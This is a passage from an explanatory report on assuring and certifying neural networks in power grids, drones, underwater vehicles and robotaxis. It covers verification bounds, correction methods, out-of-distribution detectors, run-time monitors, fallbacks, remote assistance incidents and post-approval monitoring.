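The method also proved that, on the 57-bus grid, no permitted combination of loads would make the network overload a line. This guarantee holds only for the simplified equations and a fixed set of lines, so it would need a new proof whenever the operator took a line out for maintenance.

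The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted range. On three of the grids, training a network on 60% to 100% of maximum load but using it only between 68% and 92% cut every worst case by more than 80%. On the 118-bus grid, that could still leave a violation of up to 200 MW. This remedy is also hard to apply at peak demand, when operators have the least room for error, because it would require training above 100% of maximum load. The researchers didn't train there because the optimal power flow problem often has no solution at those loads.

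A proven worst case can also be too pessimistic. The calculation lets every load vary independently, so it may put one town at 60% and its neighbour, in the same weather, at 100%. Operators could prove tighter limits if they could describe which combinations are realistic, but they would have to be sure the description was right.

### Training for a better worst case

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to the full AC equations and to grids of up to 793 buses. During training, the researchers repeatedly calculated an upper bound on the worst possible violation, using a method related to interval bounds but tighter, and penalised the network based on that bound. Ordinary training penalises only the violations that occur in the training examples.

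On the 57-bus grid, the penalty reduced the proven worst line overload to zero. The voltage results on the 793-bus grid are harder to interpret. They are in "per unit", where 1 is the nominal voltage.

| Voltage beyond its limit, 793-bus grid | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest in 5,000 test cases | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proven upper bound | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The ordinary network did better than the penalised one in the test cases, but its proven bound is 150 times worse. That bound, 53 times the nominal voltage, mostly shows that the verifier couldn't produce a useful estimate. The true worst case for the penalised network lies between 0.05 and 0.35 per unit. On a 400-kilovolt line, 0.35 per unit is 140 kilovolts, which Giraud and colleagues accept may be too much for practical use.

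The penalised network also had trouble balancing supply and demand. Over the whole 793-bus grid, its output matched demand to within about 1.3%, but the mismatch at individual buses averaged about 15%. Surpluses at some buses cancelled shortages at others in the grid-wide figure, so a certifier would have to ask for the mismatch at each bus.

### Moving an output back into the safe region

Engineers can also let the network make mistakes and correct them before they reach the grid. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) describes a simple form of this, called projection, for small generators and batteries on local networks. It requires one setting that engineers already know is safe. The corrected setting lies on the straight line between that point and the network's output:

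corrected = safe + κ × (network's output − safe)

If κ is 1, the network's output stays as it is, and if κ is 0, the safe setting replaces it. The computer looks for the largest safe κ by repeated halving. Suppose the known safe output is 60 MW, the network suggests 100 MW and the real limit is 85 MW:

| κ tried | Setting | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 MW | Yes, so try higher |
| 0.75 | 90 MW | No, so try lower |
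| 0.625 | 85 MW | Yes |
| 0.6875 | 87.5 MW | No |

After further steps, the search reaches 85 MW. The computer keeps only settings that have passed the check, so it cannot return an unsafe one as long as the starting point is safe and the check is correct. The hard part is finding a safe starting point quickly when demand changes, which is what most of the paper's method is for.

Other designs build the correction into the network. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) does this with an optimisation step and reports that the outputs met every limit in tests on grids of 118 and 9,241 buses. By contrast, penalising violations during training only discourages them, as *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) notes about one such method.

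Correction matters most in conditions the network hasn't seen. In *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, Afrin and Ardakanian (2026) trained three published types of network on normal demand for a 14-bus grid and then changed the conditions. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 cases in which the settings met every limit.

| Conditions | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet | All three after correction |
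|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Extreme weather | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Light load | 0 | 0 | 94.6 | 100 |
| Demand moved between areas | 50.9 | 7.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Heavy load | 79.2 | 0 | 99.9 | 100 |

Two networks with nearly perfect test results failed every time in extreme weather. The correction starts with an ordinary power-flow calculation of the voltages and flows that the network's proposed settings would produce. If any voltage or flow breaks a limit, the software works out how each setting affects the violations, adjusts the settings and checks again, up to 40 times. The network and the correction together took 64 to 70 milliseconds on average, compared with 220 for a conventional solver.

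Afrin and Ardakanian tested one tiny grid and don't guarantee that the correction will succeed. But a failure can't go unnoticed, because the software accepts a setting only after it passes the full check. If 40 attempts aren't enough, the operator can use a conventional solver. This safeguard may matter more for certification than a slightly better neural network.

### Thousands of limits at once

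Larger grids make the correction harder. A network that meets 99.9% of 5,000 limits still breaks five of them. In *UNION*, Park, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one network for seven grids, including the real Korean transmission grid with 4,492 buses. Before correction, the network met 99.73% of individual limits on average, but met all the limits together in only 27% of cases. On a European test grid of 1,354 buses, it met 99.34% of individual limits but produced no fully safe results. After correction, 99.56% of all cases were safe.

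Those tests varied demand by up to 10% around a fixed starting point. The researchers also tried 116 hourly snapshots of the Korean grid over five days, in which the available generators and lines changed. Only 82.8% of the corrected results met every limit, compared with 100% on the fixed Korean grid, even though the researchers kept adjusting the neural network to new data. The operating domain of a neural network for a power grid therefore has to include which equipment is in service as well as how much power people use.

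Park and colleagues also tested the network with single lines or generators removed from the grid. Its corrected settings met every limit in all cases on the two largest grids tested this way. On a 118-bus grid that had lost a generator, about 30% of cases still broke a limit after correction, and two other methods had exactly the same success rate. This suggests that adjusting generators wasn't enough to fix those cases, whichever network proposed the settings. The tests covered at most 20 line outages and 10 generator outages per grid, so they don't establish that any of the grids meets the N-1 rule.

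### Learning to run a grid by trial and error

Optimal power flow adjusts generators, but operators can also relieve an overloaded line by switching connections inside a substation, which sends the power along other routes. This costs little, but there are enormously many options. A substation with ten connections, each of which can go to either of two busbars, has 512 distinct arrangements, and twenty such substations together have about 10⁵⁴.

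Researchers use reinforcement learning to search these options. After each action, a simulator calculates the new line flows. The neural network, usually called an agent, receives a reward for each step the grid survives, and a blackout ends the run.

The French grid operator RTE made this a public contest in 2019 with the first Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition. A 2020 track added an opponent that disconnected lines, and later rounds used larger grids with more renewable power. In these competitions, agents kept simulated grids running through difficult conditions, but that doesn't establish that they would be safe to connect to a real grid.

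Research since then has moved towards AI that advises operators. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project, studies how AI can support the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), which the project helped fund, describes a way to divide switching decisions among several agents. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well agents cope with disturbances, and assumes that they recommend actions to operators instead of acting alone. Major transmission operators helped design *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tasks for comparing agents.

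Newer methods simulate the effects of possible actions before choosing one. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) combines switching with generator settings on AI4REALNET's version of the L2RPN benchmark. This is promising for safety because the simulation used to rank actions can also be used to reject any that break a limit.

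Reward alone is a poor measure of safety. An agent that saves money in 999 simulated weeks and blacks out the grid in one could earn more reward than a cautious agent that never causes a blackout, unless the penalty for a blackout is large enough. Certifiers should therefore ask for the number and causes of blackouts rather than the average reward, and for a separate check of every action against the N-1 rule.

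### Shadow operation and simulation

A car maker can test emergency braking on a closed track, but nobody can overload a line that supplies a hospital to see how a neural network responds. Developers can instead use shadow operation, in which the network receives live data but its recommendations go only into a log. Engineers later compare the recommendations with what the operators did and calculate whether each one would have kept the grid within its limits.

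A system that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 105,120 in a year. If none of them would have broken a limit, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one failure in 35,000 recommendations, or one every four months. That bound is far too high for direct control. The evidence is also weaker than the bound suggests, because successive recommendations, like successive video frames, are not independent.

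Shadow operation also can't show the consequences of following the network's advice. If the network would have switched a line at 2:00 and the operator didn't, the data at 2:05 describe a grid where the line wasn't switched. Developers have to simulate what would have happened if it had been.

Simulation can also supply the outages that a year of live data may lack. Engineers can remove every line in turn, at every hour of the year, and record whether the network's response stays within the limits. Like car makers, they must also check the simulator against reality, which they can do by replaying recorded disturbances. After that, an operator could begin with advice in one small area and with actions that staff can easily reverse.

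### False meter data

All these checks depend on accurate measurements. Operators don't measure everything on a grid, so software estimates its full state from the available meter readings. Attackers who can alter those readings may be able to make a dangerous grid look safe, or trigger an unnecessary response.

Conventional software looks for readings that contradict one another. Suppose 100 MW flows into a town and two lines carry 60 and 40 MW onward. If someone changes only the first reading to 80, the figures no longer add up and the software can reject it. If someone changes the three readings to 80, 48 and 32, they still add up and pass the check.

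A neural network that estimates the grid's state could be easier to mislead, because training doesn't necessarily teach it that power flows must add up. It can also have adversarial examples, as image networks can. Researchers have built adversarial agents that disrupt reinforcement-learning controllers in simulated voltage and congestion tasks, according to *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. A robustness proof guarantees nothing if an attacker changes the readings by more than the proof covers.

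Projection and power-flow correction don't solve this problem. If the reported demand is false, the software can approve settings that are unsafe for the real grid. Independent meters, a physical consistency check outside the network, and strict control over who can change readings and training data offer better protection. ERCOT notes that data may need more security and backup once people use it for critical decisions, even if it wasn't considered sensitive before.

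### What the rules require

NERC sets the reliability standards that grid companies in North America must follow, and enforces them under government oversight. The standards apply whatever software a company uses. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is only guidance, so NERC can't fine a company for ignoring it.

The advantage of this approach is that it regulates the result, which is possible because the limits are clear enough. But a violation is usually discovered after it happens, and a network can give unsafe advice for years before the conditions arise in which somebody follows it. Some binding rules affect AI more directly. For example, ERCOT says NERC's security standards limit its use of cloud computing, which many companies use to train networks.

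The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. Makers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. For critical infrastructure, makers normally assess their own compliance. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

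The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, EU lawmakers have to take those requirements into account when they write rules under existing vehicle and aviation law, which is why EASA is drafting its own AI specifications. Grid software has no comparable approval system, so the Act's requirements matter more there.

### Advisory software

The 2026 amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only assists people or improves performance is now less likely to count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. There was already some doubt about whether grid software counted. The Act's original preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. On that reading, a neural network that warns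 of overloads could be high-risk, while one that helps set every generator's output might not be.

Supporters of a narrow definition can argue that a person makes the decision, that protective equipment limits the damage, and that heavy paperwork would keep useful tools out of control rooms. These arguments are reasonable for a tool that drafts maintenance schedules, but weaker for one that advises staff during an emergency, when they may accept its advice without checking it.

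Forecasting software can strongly influence a power grid without recommending any action. Suppose a network predicts evening demand of 70,000 MW, and the operator arranges 2,500 MW of reserve. If demand reaches 73,000 MW and no other supply is available, the operator has to disconnect customers who use 500 MW. Nobody could have fully checked the forecast in advance, whereas a computer can check a proposed generator setting against every known limit in a fraction of a second.

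EASA's test for aviation tools, which is whether somebody fully and independently verifies the output, therefore seems better suited to grids than the distinction between advice and control. An advisory network could need fairly little evidence of its own if every suggestion has to pass a separate power-flow and N-1 check. A forecasting network that determines how much reserve to buy should need more evidence, including its largest errors in heatwaves and cold spells, even though it doesn't control any equipment.

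## Unfamiliar inputs, fallbacks and human supervisors

Heatwaves are hard for a demand-forecasting network partly because its training data contain so few of them. Every setting has such conditions, and nobody can list them all in advance, so engineers add safeguards that operate while the machine is running. A detector can recognise inputs the network is unlikely to handle, a simpler controller can take over, and the machine can move to a fallback state, such as stopping or landing. Often a person also supervises. Any of these safeguards can fail, so each needs its own evidence that it works.

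### Unfamiliar, ambiguous and confidently wrong

Suppose an underwater vehicle's network has learned to tell pipes from oil barrels. A sea turtle is an unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", input because it is unlike anything in the training data. A pipe seen end-on is an ambiguous input because it looks much like a barrel from that angle, even if the training data contains many such images. A confident mistake is a wrong answer given with high confidence, such as 99% for "barrel" when the object is a turtle or an ordinary pipe.

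If the network is unsure whether an object is a pipe, a second look from another angle may settle it. If the object is a turtle and the network has no "turtle" label, more looks won't produce one. When the network is confident but wrong, its output gives no warning, so something outside the network has to catch the mistake.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many detectors confuse these cases. Some detectors measure how unsure the network is about which label applies, and others measure how unusual its internal features are. Neither measurement establishes whether the input is unlike the training data. Training a network to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a dog.

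### What the main methods guarantee

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the outputs it gives with 90% confidence are right. Engineers can measure this on test data and rescale the confidences to fit. The calibration holds only on average, and only for inputs like those in the test data. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives an example of a prediction that is perfectly calibrated overall but not for particular inputs. An underwater network that reports 90% confidence for every image could be right on 94% of those in clearer water but only 14% of those in silt. If silt makes up 5% of the images, the network is still perfectly calibrated overall.

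An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. Their disagreement can help to separate ambiguity from a lack of relevant training:

| Network A | Network B | Average | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% pipe, 50% barrel | 50% pipe, 50% barrel | 50% each | The image is ambiguous |
| 100% pipe | 100% barrel | 50% each | The training data don't settle the answer |

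Ensembles come with no guarantee, because all the networks may make the same confident mistake. Li and colleagues also point out that as the amount of familiar training data grows, the networks agree more, even on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with a related method, more training data worsened the detection of unfamiliar images.

Distance-based detectors use the features a network computes just before it chooses a label. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

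d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features for the new input, μ is the average list for one class, and Σ describes how the features normally vary together. The detector raises an alarm if the input is too far from every class. It works only if unfamiliar inputs have unusual features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this distance could pick out dogs. Given one image of a dog and one from a familiar class, the detector would rank the dog as less familiar 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats.

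Conformal prediction comes with a real mathematical guarantee. Instead of one label it produces a set of labels, and the engineer chooses how often the set must contain the right one. For 95%, the steps are:

1. Collect 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
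4. For a new image, include every label with a confidence of at least 0.20.

If the network gives 55% for pipe, 40% for barrel and 5% for canister, the set is pipe and barrel. The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This is true for any network, but a poor one will produce sets too large to be useful.

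The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new image could have swapped places with any of the others without changing the probabilities. Moving the vehicle from a clear bay to a river mouth breaks this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average, so if 5% of images contain silt, the sets could omit the right label in every one of those and still meet the 95% target. The sets also can't include a label the classifier doesn't have, such as "turtle".

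### Detectors under realistic change

Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors of unfamiliar images on 14 networks. When the alarm threshold was set so that 95% of familiar images passed, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed on average. Larger networks did better, but even one trained on internet-scale data had more than 5% error that no detector using its features could remove.

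Engineers can also train a network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most of the benchmarks, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions. That loss outweighs the benefit for a car that has to keep recognising pedestrians in fog. Li and colleagues suggest that developers first decide whether they want a network to flag a change in conditions or remain accurate despite it.

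A perfect statistical model of the familiar data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar readings follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. Given one reading of each kind, a detector that flags the less probable reading under the familiar distribution picks the unfamiliar one about 86% of the time. A cruder detector that flags the higher reading is right about 92% of the time. It does better because it relies on knowing where the unfamiliar readings lie, which engineers usually don't know.

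Results from 2026 suggest that a detector's success on one kind of image does little to predict its success on another. *SABRE* (2026) compares detectors on photographs of nature and on microscope images of human tissue, using a score where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it uses | Nature photos | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Raw scores for all classes | 98.5 | 43.6 |
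| MCM | Match between image and class names | 97.7 | 31.2 |
| MSP | Highest confidence | 87.9 | 29.9 |

A detector that scores below 50 tends to rate familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones. Distance-based detectors did better on tissue images. The system in *SABRE* raised its score on these images from 51.8 to 76.3 by giving unreliable detectors no weight, but it still misranked about one in four pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images. Tissue images differ greatly from sonar images, but a sonar developer who picks a detector for its results on ordinary photographs also risks choosing one that works poorly on the images it will actually receive.

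*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also finds that no detector is best in all cases. The Mahalanobis distance works well when the familiar classes form tight clusters and worse when they are broad and varied. *ODP-Bench* (2025) covers the related task of predicting a network's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. It tests 10 methods with 1,444 trained networks on 29 datasets, and finds that they work for some changes, such as artificial corruption of images, but not for all complex real-world ones. An aviation authority or classification society should therefore ask for detector results from the machine's operating domain, with several kinds of unfamiliar input that the developers didn't use for tuning.

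### Handing control to something simpler

A run-time monitor can check whether the network's output is safe to act on, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. Most designs follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller to use.

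Suppose a network steers a drone around a bridge at 10 metres per second, and a separate range sensor measures the distance to the structure. The safe controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds:

```
stopping distance     10 × 0.2 + 10² / (2 × 5)  =  12.0 m
travel between checks 10 × 0.1                  =   1.0 m
sensor error                                    =   0.5 m
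switch at                                          13.5 m
```

The claim that the drone won't fly into the bridge now depends on the sensor, this arithmetic, the switch and the brakes. Engineers can assure those by conventional methods, without interpreting the network's weights. However, the drone will sometimes brake when the network was about to turn away.

Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, works in a similar way. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft level and pulling up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches to such backups. In the first, engineers thoroughly verify the backup controller, monitor and switch in advance. In the second, they don't assume that the backup controller is safe, and the system checks an escape plan during operation.

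Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the latter approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Before accepting a command, the system computes a backup plan starting from the position the command would lead to. If the plan passes a safety check, the system accepts the command and stores the plan. Otherwise, it carries out the plan it stored one step earlier. Mehmood and colleagues proved the design safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

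According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the safe controller in the traditional design stays in charge permanently once it takes over. The paper's version can return control to the network and retrain it to behave more safely. Returning control is useful because a delivery drone, for example, shouldn't have to abandon its trip after one gust. Retraining in operation is harder to certify because it changes the network after approval.

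All these designs need a definition of danger that simple software can check. Distance to a wall and the limits of a power grid are easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether a camera network has missed a pedestrian. A rule can reject a detected car that vanishes between two frames, but finding a person the network never detected takes a second sensor, which may fail in the same conditions as the camera, such as fog.

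The standards body ASTM has made run-time assurance a standard for drones. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers the method as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. The system has an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. The complex function doesn't need the usual aviation records, so a maker could use a component from the car industry or one whose source code is unavailable. The maker can also update that function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. The appendices apply the method to a machine-learning autopilot, among other examples.

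ASTM acknowledges that the architecture won't suit every use. The standard also doesn't cover hardware and software integration, where a delay could make a correct switch come too late. Run-time protection doesn't replace the other evidence. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, tests reveal the failures a monitor must catch and help set its thresholds, and formal verification supplies the limits the monitor enforces.

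### How many alarms are real

Suppose a network makes one error per 1,000 decisions, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors but wrongly rejects 1% of the good outputs. In a million decisions:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wrong outputs | 100 | 900 |
| 999,000 good outputs | 989,010 | 9,990 |

The monitor reduces the rate of unsafe outputs that reach the machine from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. But over a million decisions it raises 10,890 alarms, of which only 900, about 8%, are real. At one decision per second, that is an alarm about every minute and a half.

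With the same monitor, a better network lowers the share of alarms that are real. If the network makes one error per 10,000 decisions, that share is below 1%. For half the alarms to be real with the original network, the monitor would have to wrongly reject 0.09% of good outputs rather than 1%. Raising an alarm only after two rejections in a row could achieve this if false alarms were independent, but low sun that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next one too.

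The 90% in this example is optimistic for unfamiliar inputs. If all the network's errors came from inputs like those in Li and colleagues' tests, a confidence detector that passed 95% of good outputs would catch fewer than 400 of the 1,000 errors and raise about 50,000 false alarms. Monitors that check physical limits can do much better, so they are worth using wherever such limits exist.

### Where a machine can go when it gives up

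The cost of a false alarm depends on what the machine does next.

| Machine | Usual fallback | What has to work | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Brake in its lane or pull over | Brakes, and a view of the roadside if it pulls over | Fast roads, level crossings, the path of a fire engine |
| Drone | Land, or open a parachute | Enough battery and a clear landing place | Above crowds, traffic or power lines |
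| Underwater vehicle | Drop a weight and float up | The release mechanism | Under ice, a platform or a ship |
| Power grid | Use conventional software or settings that have passed a check | Settings that suit current demand | During a fast disturbance |

An underwater vehicle beneath ice has to find its way back to open water, so its fallback needs the same navigation that may just have failed. A grid has to keep running, though its operators can disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest. In both cases, the fallback may need as much assurance as normal operation.

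A fallback can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the driverless car braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over out of traffic, which pulled the person forward.

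The car's mistake was to pull over with a person on the ground in front of it. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, since a stationary car in a live lane can cause another one. But the car relied on perception to choose this fallback, so a fallback meant to limit the effects of errors was itself vulnerable to error. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, after the recall and after Cruise had left the robotaxi business.

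Stopping can be reasonable for one car but dangerous when a whole fleet does it at once, a hazard that a safety analysis considering one car at a time would miss. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction", AP reported. Some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic. A message on one car's screen said staff would come within five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Police reported no injuries. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) adds that there were minor collisions and that a suspected system failure had triggered the safety stops.

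### Remote assistance in a blackout

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff whom a car can ask for help. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on 20 December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

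During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data cited by city officials in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

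Such a backlog forms when many cars ask for help at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute. That is plenty if requests arrive at random, but if 700 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits five minutes in traffic. Some stalled cars also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

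Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It has since started giving cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars' decisions there are good enough.

### Does a supervisor make up for an uncertified network?

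Developers can argue that a network needs less evidence if a person supervises it, and NERC's guidance on AI in grid control rooms calls for human operators to make the final decisions. This argument depends on the supervisor noticing an error, understanding it, having time to respond and being able to act. Even if each condition had a 90% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the supervisor would prevent only about 66% (0.9⁴) of the errors.

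People tend to rely too much on automation that is usually right, so they often miss its errors. This is called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the people using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, people followed it about 65% of the time, even though correct instruments were available. The volunteers were students, and trained pilots may do better.

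Frequent false alarms create the opposite temptation, which is to ignore the alarms. With the monitor described above, 92% of alarms are false, so a supervisor who dismissed every one without looking would usually be right, but would let through every error the monitor had caught.

A car that can request help from a person avoids part of the problem, because the person doesn't have to watch for trouble. But it can send a request only when its software detects a difficulty, so it sends none when the software makes a mistake with high confidence. The person can also answer wrongly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a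 remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, uses this case to question the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also suggests that a slow connection or an agent without an American driving licence might have caused the error. There is no direct evidence for either explanation so far. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines doesn't explain the error, and the car was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second should have made little difference.

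Delays matter far more when the machine is moving. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 7 metres during a round trip of half a second, not counting the time the person needs to think. People inside the vehicle don't have this delay, but they still need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels between 60 and 800 metres in that time.

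Remote staff also have limited control over the cars. They usually give advice rather than steer, though Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Several companies design their cars to pull over or stop if the connection fails, which is prudent, but this fallback has to work without human help.

Grid control rooms come closer to meeting the conditions. Operators are trained specialists with written procedures, and the N-1 rule is meant to give them time after a first failure. An advisory network that adds to their workload or doesn't fit their procedures could use up that time. In the Iberian blackout, staff had no such time. Human approval is a reasonable safeguard for a switching plan an hour ahead, but it is too slow to protect against a fault that develops in seconds.

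### When human oversight works

The best argument for human oversight is that people can deal with situations nobody planned for. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the car stopped and a remote agent called the emergency services. The agent later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to the NTSB. A network trained only to drive could not have taken responsibility for the emergency call. The car was already stationary when the agent dealt with the collision, and the agent had a clear task and enough time.

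Waymo's low injury rate also counts in favour of this arrangement, because its cars had remote staff throughout. For the same reason, the rate can't show how the cars would perform alone. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't estimate how much of the safety depends on the staff. Regulators should require companies to report how often staff intervene, along with crashes and mileage.

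EASA considers a human "in the loop" insufficient without a workable role that includes training, alerts, and means of override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal conditions. In practice, the machine should reach a stable state before it signals for help. The supervisor should see the camera image or meter readings as well as the network's conclusion, and there should be enough staff to respond when every machine needs help at once. Software should also reject any network output that breaks a rule the software can check.

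ASTM's standard allows a person to serve as the recovery function, and that person should be tested like any other component. An operator could insert known errors between long stretches of normal work in simulated shifts, and record how many the supervisors catch and how quickly. By the 3/n rule, the supervisors would have to catch about 300 errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%.

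## Changes and monitoring after approval

A monitor, fallback or supervisor that works at approval may not work a year later, because the software and its surroundings change. The evidence behind a certificate covers one version of a network in one set of conditions, so somebody has to keep checking after approval that it still applies.

### Changes in the world and in the software

Drift is a change in a network's conditions of use after training. For example, a road authority may introduce a new sign, a camera lens may get scratched, or a wind farm may connect to a power grid. The network's weights stay the same, but its error rate can rise.

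Sometimes the right answer changes even though the inputs stay familiar. If many households install heat pumps, a cold evening brings more electricity demand than the same evening did before. A detector of unfamiliar inputs won't flag this, because the weather data look normal. A grid operator will still find out within a day by comparing the forecast with actual demand. An underwater vehicle has no such measurement to compare its outputs with, so somebody has to label a sample of its images by hand.

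The software changes when engineers install a new version, or when the network keeps learning in service. Continual learning could help a network adapt to drift, but the network would soon differ from the one the assessors approved. Drones that learned separately would also end up with different networks, and each could learn from faulty or malicious data. Aviation's draft standard currently excludes networks that keep learning in service. Engineers can get much of the benefit by collecting data in service and retraining the network offline. They can then test the new version, which stays fixed in service, before installing it.

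### Why fixing one error can create another

If a network keeps missing faded stop signs, engineers might add 500 pictures of them and retrain it. Retraining adjusts all the weights to fit the new mix of images, so the network may start to mistake faded red shop awnings for stop signs.

Regression tests look for this kind of damage by running old tests on the new version. Suppose a developer has 10,000 recorded driving scenarios:

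| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 9,550 | 150 |
| Old version failed | 200 | 100 |

An updated model can lower the failure rate from 3% to 2.5% and still fail 150 scenarios that the old version handled. Engineers need to examine each of those failures before release. If they keep retraining until every scenario passes, the tests effectively become training data, so some scenarios must stay hidden from the people doing the training.

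Regression tests cover only situations that somebody has recorded, so developers often also release a new version in stages, installing it on a few machines first and on more if nothing goes wrong. This catches common faults quickly but takes longer to catch rare ones.

### Waymo and the school buses

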